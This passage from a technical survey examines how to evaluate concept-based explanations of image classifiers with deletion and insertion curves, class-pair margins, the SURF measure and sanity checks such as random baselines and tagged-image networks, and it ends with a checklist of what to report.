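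This fits with the jerseys that Ghorbani and colleagues found for "basketball" in 2019. If jerseys add equally to both logits, deleting them won't change the margin over volleyball, but the example doesn't test that. It gives each contribution as a percentage of the positive total for its own logit, so the percentages for one logit can't be subtracted from those for the other. If the totals were 20 for basketball and 15 for volleyball, a concept that contributed 10% to each would add 2 and 1.5, increasing the margin by 0.5 despite the equal percentages. With the raw contributions, a researcher could rank the shared concepts for the pair and draw a margin curve without choosing between a target basis and a foil basis.

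### Tests that start from image segments

HU-MCD and ConEx define their concepts with segments of photographs, so the concepts follow the outlines of objects better than square crops do.

HU-MCD, the method of Grobrügge and colleagues, takes its multi-directional concepts from MCD and assigns whatever these concepts don't cover to a remainder. The last hidden activation is the sum of the concept parts and the remainder. Multiplying each part by the class weights gives its relevance, and the relevances add up to the full logit. Grobrügge and colleagues report that C-Deletion and C-Insertion on ImageNet support their scores, and that HU-MCD explains the model more faithfully than earlier methods.

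The strength of such a result depends on where the deletion takes place. Masking the segments in the photograph is a harder test than subtracting one part from the last hidden activation, because that subtraction lowers the logit by exactly the part's relevance, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The remainder helps in judging any curve. In the method's illustrative example, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of what the class depends on lies outside them. The same calculation would work for a class pair using θ_a − θ_b, the difference between the two classes' weights. A set of beagle concepts might cover most of the beagle weights but little of this difference, which would suggest that the curve leaves out much of the contrast between the classes.

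Elisha and colleagues designed ConEx to find named concepts automatically. A language-based procedure proposes attributes for a class, and a segmentation model then looks for them in the photographs. Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx outperformed earlier saliency and concept methods on several measures of faithfulness, in experiments on ImageNet, two other main datasets and five networks.

ConEx uses a deletion to compute part of its explanation. It zeroes the regions where concept k is strong and gives the concept the weight

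w_k = (p − p_without k) / (p + ε),

where p is the probability of the class. A later deletion test that zeroes similar regions and tracks the same probability will tend to favour these weights, because they already contain the answer to its first step. A test with a different replacement, such as inpainting, would be more independent.

The weights also describe only one class. If zeroing the ears halved the probabilities of both beagle and foxhound, the ears would get a weight of about 0.5 for beagle despite having no effect on the margin.

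### Why the scores do not form a league table

These numbers can't be put in one ranking, even within a single study. In Visual-TCAV, the top concepts have a deletion area of 9.68 on VGG16 and 14.23 on ResNet50V2, where lower is better. But removing the concept lowered the VGG16 logit by only about 3.0 from a start of 11.2, while it lowered the ResNet50V2 logit by about 8.5 from 18.5. VGG16 has the lower area because its logits start smaller.

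Across studies, the protocols differ in almost everything else as well.

| Study | Output | What each step deletes | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visser and colleagues | Margin between two classes | One of 10 concepts | Larger lift |
| De Santis and colleagues | Logit of one class | A tenth of one concept's excess over random images | Smaller area |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Accuracy | One of 25 concepts | Larger area over the curve |
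| *FaCT* | Top logit and overall accuracy | Concepts from a list of 8,192 or more | Steeper drop |

FACE's deletion score of 0.891 cannot be rescaled into a change in the beagle margin, because it is an average loss of accuracy, and accuracy and the margin can change independently. The steps also differ in size. One of 25 concepts may cover a dog's whole head, while one of 16,384 may respond only to the white stripe on its face, so a slower drop with 16,384 concepts is weak evidence of the ranking's quality.

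Comparisons are meaningful only when one thing changes. A researcher comparing two rankings should use the same network, images, concepts, edit and output for both, as *FaCT* does. A researcher comparing two concept bases should keep the ranking method fixed. For class pairs, running CRAFT, FACE and a shared autoencoder on the same 202 pairs, with the true margin as the starting point, would be more informative than collecting separate single-class scores.

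## Checking that the test itself can be trusted

A deletion curve tests a ranking only if a bad ranking would have given a worse curve. To check this, a researcher can corrupt one part of the explanation, such as the order of the scores or the concept vectors, and repeat the test. If the curve barely changes, the test doesn't measure that part.

### Beating chance and beating size

Random order is the weakest baseline, but it allows an exact comparison. There are 45 ways to delete two of ten concepts, so a researcher can compute the margin for each and rank CCI's choice among them. A random choice would come first once in 45 attempts on average. Over 202 class pairs, random choices would have an average percentile of 50, with a standard error of about 2 points if the pairs were independent. An average of 60 would therefore be very unlikely to be luck, but it would still be only slightly better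 than chance.

A ranking can also beat chance just because its top items are large. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues tested for this in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), using CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Their network divides a photograph into segments and scores each one for named concepts. It then adds up the segments' evidence for each species, multiplying each segment's contribution by an attention weight. They deleted and inserted segments in several orders on 3,000 test images. A better order gives a lower deletion area and a higher insertion area.

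| Order of segments | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 |
| Random, matched for area | 0.497 | 0.647 |
| Largest segment first | 0.475 | 0.657 |
| Attention weight only | 0.445 | 0.670 |
| Attention weight times concept evidence | 0.444 | 0.670 |

The full score lowers the deletion area by 0.111 compared with random order. Deleting the largest segments first achieves 72% of that improvement without using any information about the network. Comparing the full score only with random order would therefore make the score look much better than it is.

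The attention weights alone do almost exactly as well as the full score, although they don't use the concepts. The curves therefore show that the network's attention finds the segments that matter, but provide almost no evidence about the concept names attached to those segments. Eisenberg and colleagues draw the same conclusion and check the names separately against CUB's annotations of each bird's visible attributes. On mean average precision, which is higher when the correct attributes rank nearer the top, the full score gets 18.4%, names attached by attention alone get 17.1%, and random attributes get 11.2%. But among the top five names, attention alone is correct more often than the full score (29.9% compared with 26.3%), so the evidence that the concept scores improve the names is weak.

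A similar control for class pairs would rank concepts by how much of the activation each deletion removes. For coefficient zeroing, this is u_i times the length of the CAV. The ranking ignores the weights of the last layer, so it contains no information about beagles or foxhounds. It could still beat random order at lowering the margin, because on images that the classifier labels "beagle", removing more of the activation will usually remove more of the evidence for beagle. CCI+ should therefore have to beat this ranking as well as random order. CCI− is harder to match this way because it has to raise the margin.

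### Random directions, new seeds and random weights

Shuffling the scores tests the ranking but leaves the concept vectors unchanged. To test the vectors, a researcher can replace them with random ones, compute new CCI scores and draw the curves again. With a linear head, the lift in concept space will still be positive, as explained earlier, but the researcher can usefully compare how large it is with real concepts and with random ones.

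The strength of a random-vector control depends heavily on how the vector is drawn. If its 2,048 entries come from a normal distribution, the vector is nearly at right angles to any given activation, and projecting it out removes about 1/2,048 of the activation's squared length on average. Almost any real concept would have a larger effect. If the entries are instead uniform between 0 and 1, two random vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, and projecting one out can remove much of the activation. Neither kind of vector resembles an NMF concept. A fairer control would run the same extraction on crops from unrelated classes. If fire engine concepts gave the same lift for beagle over foxhound, the result would not depend on finding anything specific to beagles.

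Repeating the extraction with new random seeds tests whether the concepts are reproducible. The curves alone can't show this, because different concepts can produce similar curves. Suppose one run finds a muzzle concept with a CCI of 2.5 and an ear concept with 0.5, while another finds an upper-head concept with 1.6 and a lower-head concept with 1.4. Deleting both concepts lowers the margin by 3.0 in either run, even though the explanations differ. A researcher should therefore match each concept to the one with the highest cosine similarity in the other run, then compare their scores. If the top concept has no close match, its rank may be due to the random seed.

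Another common check is to randomise the classifier's weights. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the classifier learned. Møller and colleagues applied this check to the network they trained to produce heatmaps. The rank correlation between heatmaps for the original classifier and for the randomised one was 0.051, so the heatmaps changed. They do not find this surprising, since their network receives information about the image only through the classifier's internal activations.

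For concept curves, this check applies to the scores and not to the curve. If a researcher replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, the CCI scores should change completely, and it would be a sign of failure if they stayed the same. The new scores would still give the best possible concept-space curve because CCI scores are exact for any linear head, so a good curve is expected even when the classifier is useless.

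### Predicting every logit from the explanation

The controls so far test deletion curves by changing their inputs. Kumar and Ahuja replace deletion with a measure called SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness. They reject deletion tests because, as described earlier, nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept and edited activations may be unrealistic. SURF leaves the activation unchanged and measures how well the explanation predicts the classifier's output.

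To do this, it needs a surrogate, a rule for turning the explanation into logits. Kumar and Ahuja want this rule to be simple, since it stands for the reasoning that a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use every part of the explanation, and the error should cover all classes. Their rule for class c is a weighted sum:

ẑ_c = Σ α_{c,k} u_{c,k}, summed over the concepts k,

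where u_{c,k} is the coefficient of concept k in the basis for class c, and α_{c,k} is the importance that the explanation gives that concept. SURF then reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |z_c − ẑ_c| over all classes and images. The probability error is half the sum of |p_c − p̂_c| over the classes, averaged over images, where p and p̂ are the probabilities computed from the true and predicted logits. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the probability that the surrogate puts on the wrong classes.

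The earlier example of a missing foxhound feature shows why errors outside the target class matter. The rebuilt beagle logit was exactly right, but the rebuilt foxhound logit was so low that the explanation ranked the wrong breed higher. If these were the only classes, SURF's logit error would be 2 and its probability error 0.68.

SURF can still miss an error in a margin when there are many classes. Suppose the only error among 1,000 logits is 6.5 on foxhound. The average logit error is then 0.0065, but the margin of beagle over foxhound is wrong by 6.5. The probability error will also be small if foxhound is unlikely both before and after. Conversely, adding 2 to every predicted logit gives a logit error of 2 but leaves every margin correct. For class pairs, it would be better to keep SURF's surrogate and report the average error in the margin.

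### What happens with random importances

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the 101 object classes of Caltech-101. The perfect explanation was the last layer itself, with one concept per class. Each concept's direction was that of the class's weight vector, and its importance was the vector's length. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and finally replaced the directions as well.

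One older measure comes from ICE, which rebuilds the activation and passes it through the original last layer. The other comes from ConceptSHAP, which scores concepts with Shapley values and trains a small network to rebuild the activation. The table gives the probability error, averaged over ten seeds.

| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts, true importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
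| True concepts, random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts, random importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gives a perfect faithfulness score even when the importances are random, because it never uses them. A user could therefore receive a meaningless ranking of concepts with a perfect score. ConceptSHAP's measure is worse, because it scores random concepts higher than true ones. It does not use the importances either, and its trained network has about a million parameters, which may be enough to recover the right class from random directions.

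SURF's error rises at each step, as it should, but the check somewhat favours it. The surrogate has the same form as the last layer, so when the explanation is the last layer, the error must be zero. The probability error also hardly distinguishes random importances from a completely random explanation, at 0.862 and 0.883. Agreement on the top class distinguishes them easily, falling from 97.5% to 1.3%. But agreement alone would not have revealed most of the damage done by random importances, so the two measures are more useful together.

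Kumar and Ahuja did not run this check on deletion tests, so their case against those tests rests on argument. The algebra of the last layer shows roughly what the check would have found in concept space. A deletion curve would detect random importances, because a random order has no lift on average, but it could miss random directions with exact scores, as noted above.

| Measure | Detects random importances | Detects random directions |
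|---|---|---|
| ICE's reconstruction | No | Yes |
| Deletion lift in concept space, linear head | Yes, on average | No, if their scores are exact |
| SURF | Yes | Yes |

ICE's measure and the deletion curve make up for each other's weaknesses, so reporting both the error in the rebuilt margin and the deletion lift checks for both kinds of failure, even without SURF.

### The SURF benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the Caltech-101 classifier, with five concepts per class. The last column gives the share of images where the surrogate's top class matched the classifier's.

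| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder, which does best, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. It learned 505 concepts shared by all classes, matching the other methods' total, with five active at a time. Its lead also depends on the network. In the supplement, its probability error is 0.226 on InceptionV3 but 0.567 on VGG11, not far below ICE's 0.616.

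CRAFT picks the right class for 90.6% of images, but its probability error is almost the same as that of the completely random explanation. This would happen if its predicted logits were in roughly the right order but much too small, because small logits give nearly equal probabilities. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance between 0 and 1, so a Sobol index times a coefficient need not equal a contribution to the logit. ICE's importances in this benchmark are TCAV scores, which have the same problem.

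For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each importance to the dot product of the concept vector and the class weights, which suits their surrogate. CRAFT's importances are calculated differently, so some of the gap between these methods and CRAFT may come from the units of the scores. If CRAFT's NMF concepts had the same kind of importance, ẑ_c would equal the rebuilt logit apart from the constant term, and SURF would measure only the reconstruction error.

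Sobol indices with the wrong scale can still rank the concepts correctly, and a deletion curve tests only the ranking. Kumar and Ahuja could fairly reply that a test should judge the indices themselves, because those are what users see. Fitting one multiplier per method on the training images and then recomputing SURF would show how much of the error is due to scale.

Grobrügge and colleagues concluded from a deletion test, which masked image segments, that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. On the SURF benchmark, this holds only when both methods use few concepts, and MCD does better as the number grows. MCD and HU-MCD both improve steadily with more concepts before levelling off, while CRAFT and ICE improve only slightly or get worse on at least one of the two errors. Because the ranking can depend on the number of concepts, a comparison at a single number is incomplete.

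SURF applies only to the last layer because its surrogate is linear, so it can't yet replace deletion tests at earlier layers, where the case against those tests is strongest.

### Classifiers whose reasons are known

None of these checks compares the scores with the classifier's true reasons, which are normally unknown. De Santis and colleagues trained networks whose reasons they could find out. They pasted a tag, a coloured square with a letter on it, onto photographs of cucumbers (C), taxis (T) and zebras (Z). They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images. A network could then learn to recognise the object, the tag or both.

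To see whether each network had learned the object or the tag, the researchers tested it on 200 photographs per class with the wrong tag, such as a cucumber with a T. If accuracy stays high, the object matters more than the tag, and the attributions should give it more weight. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly mistook for taxis. Visual-TCAV's attributions changed accordingly, with less weight on the cucumber and more on the T.

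TCAV failed by giving high scores to both objects and tags for every network trained with tags, even though the drop in accuracy showed that their importance differed between networks. TCAV counts only how often a concept's effect is positive, so a small effect and a large one can get the same score.

The networks also ignored the Z. The one trained with tags on every image classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z almost no importance. If De Santis and colleagues had assumed that the network used every tag they planted, they would have counted this correct result as an error.

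*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in a network that classified its training images perfectly but used only the objects near the edge of the image, though those in the centre were equally informative. The study therefore uses a network whose weights were set by hand. This 17-layer network identifies the most common of several colours by counting pixels, so each class's logit is the number of pixels of its colour.

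The correct contrastive scores for such a network follow from the pixel counts. If an image has 300 red pixels, 200 blue and 100 green, the margin of red over blue is 100. The red patch should score +300, the blue −200 and the green 0. A score for the red logit alone would be 0 for both the blue and green patches.

*AttributionLab* can also imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. In this mode, any colour the network wasn't designed for activates extra channels with random connections to the rest of the network. Painting the green patch an unfamiliar grey to delete it could then change the margin, even though the patch's correct score is zero. As a result, perfect scores could produce a poor curve. *AttributionLab* concludes that the usual deletion tests are unreliable on such inputs. Failure in a hand-built network is strong evidence against an attribution method,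 but a method that passes may still fail on a trained network.

The zebra result also shows a drawback of CCI's zero baseline. That network favors "zebra" over "taxi" because a T is missing, so the margin would already favor zebra at the baseline, and CCI would not attribute that preference to any concept. Deletion would not reveal the omission, because there is no T to delete, but adding a T to the photograph would.

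Tagged images could test contrastive scores directly. A researcher could add one tag to the training photographs of beagles and foxhounds only, and a second tag to those of beagles only. If the network learned both tags, the shared tag should have a large P and a large Q of opposite sign, giving a CCI near zero, while the beagle tag should have a clearly positive CCI. An importance score for beagle alone would probably rank both tags highly. Swapping the tags on new photographs would confirm which tags the network uses.

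### When insertion and deletion disagree

Evidence that the two curves can contradict each other comes mainly from older work on heatmaps. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared six heatmap methods on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. It used three networks: a standard ResNet18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network.

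The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. The rank correlation between deletion and insertion, calculated from the published rankings, is −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71 on the three networks. GradCAM came first on insertion every time, but last on deletion for two networks and fifth for the third. On the standard network, it was the only method that beat random order on insertion and the only one that did worse than random order on deletion.

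Nielsen and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the replaced pixels, which the networks never saw in training, and consider both tests unreliable. Another explanation is that the two curves covered different images. Deletion stopped after removing 45% of the pixels, so its curve covers images with at least 55% of the pixels intact. Insertion stopped after restoring 45%, so its curve covers images with at least 55% of the pixels missing. A method could do well on one range and badly on the other without contradiction.

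The alternative metric adds a small multiple of the heatmap to the image and records how far accuracy falls. Plain and smoothed gradients did best. This result partly follows from the metric's design, because a small step along the gradient changes the output faster than an equal step in any other direction. Like the last-layer deletion test, the new metric favours a method that computes almost the same quantity as the metric itself.

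For full concept curves drawn by zeroing coefficients on a linear head, the insertion and deletion areas for the margin can't disagree, as shown earlier, so a disagreement would mean a bug in the code. At earlier layers, a disagreement may be real and is worth reporting rather than averaging away.

The scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Møller and colleagues tested three heatmap methods on a ConvNeXt network, replacing pixels with noise, zeros or a blurred image. They scored each method by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so higher scores are better.

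| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The three methods stay in the same order, which is reassuring, but the large gaps between them make this an easy case. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE falls from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with blur, so methods closer together might well have changed places. For concepts, the corresponding choice is between coefficient zeroing and projection, and a ranking that scores best under both is more convincing than one that scores best under only one.

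### Explanations trained to do well on the curve

Møller and colleagues trained the Ra-NEM method to maximise the insertion area. During training, it repeatedly keeps a random number of its top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and adjusts the heatmap to raise the probability of the predicted class. It had the best average score across four ImageNet classifiers, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. But on VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, even though it was trained for the metric.

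Training on the curve is a reasonable way to find important pixels, and Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on images they had not used for training. But a high score is weaker evidence for Ra-NEM than for a method not trained on the curve, because it mainly shows that the training worked. Varying the replacement value doesn't fully solve this, since the training already used noise, zeros and blur. They also found that Ra-NEM needs to remove only 16.8% of an image to change a ResNet50's prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE, but this is another deletion test that replaces pixels with zeros.

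Møller and colleagues point out that Ra-NEM's values give only an order and do not estimate how far the output would fall. The same would be true of the concept order with the smallest deletion area, found by the subset search described earlier. No other order would have a smaller area on those images, but it would include no scores to check. An independent test would use new images and a different kind of edit, such as masking the photograph if the order was optimised in concept space.

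### What to report

A report of a deletion or insertion test on class pairs should state:

- the classifier, the layer, and whether everything after that layer is linear
- how the researchers chose the class pairs, how many pairs share a class, and which images they used for ranking and for drawing the curves
- which classes the concept basis came from, how many concepts it has, and how much the concepts and scores change with new seeds
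- the difference between the true and rebuilt margins, and how often their signs differ
- the score, its baseline, and which concept goes first in at least one worked example
- the edit, the replacement value, and the cosines between the concept vectors
- the margin after every step for each ranking, as well as the lift
- the results for random order, order by size, the class-wise order from both ends, and a basis from unrelated classes
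- whether anyone tuned or trained the method on the same kind of curve
- what the error bars cover: images, class pairs, target classes or repeated runs
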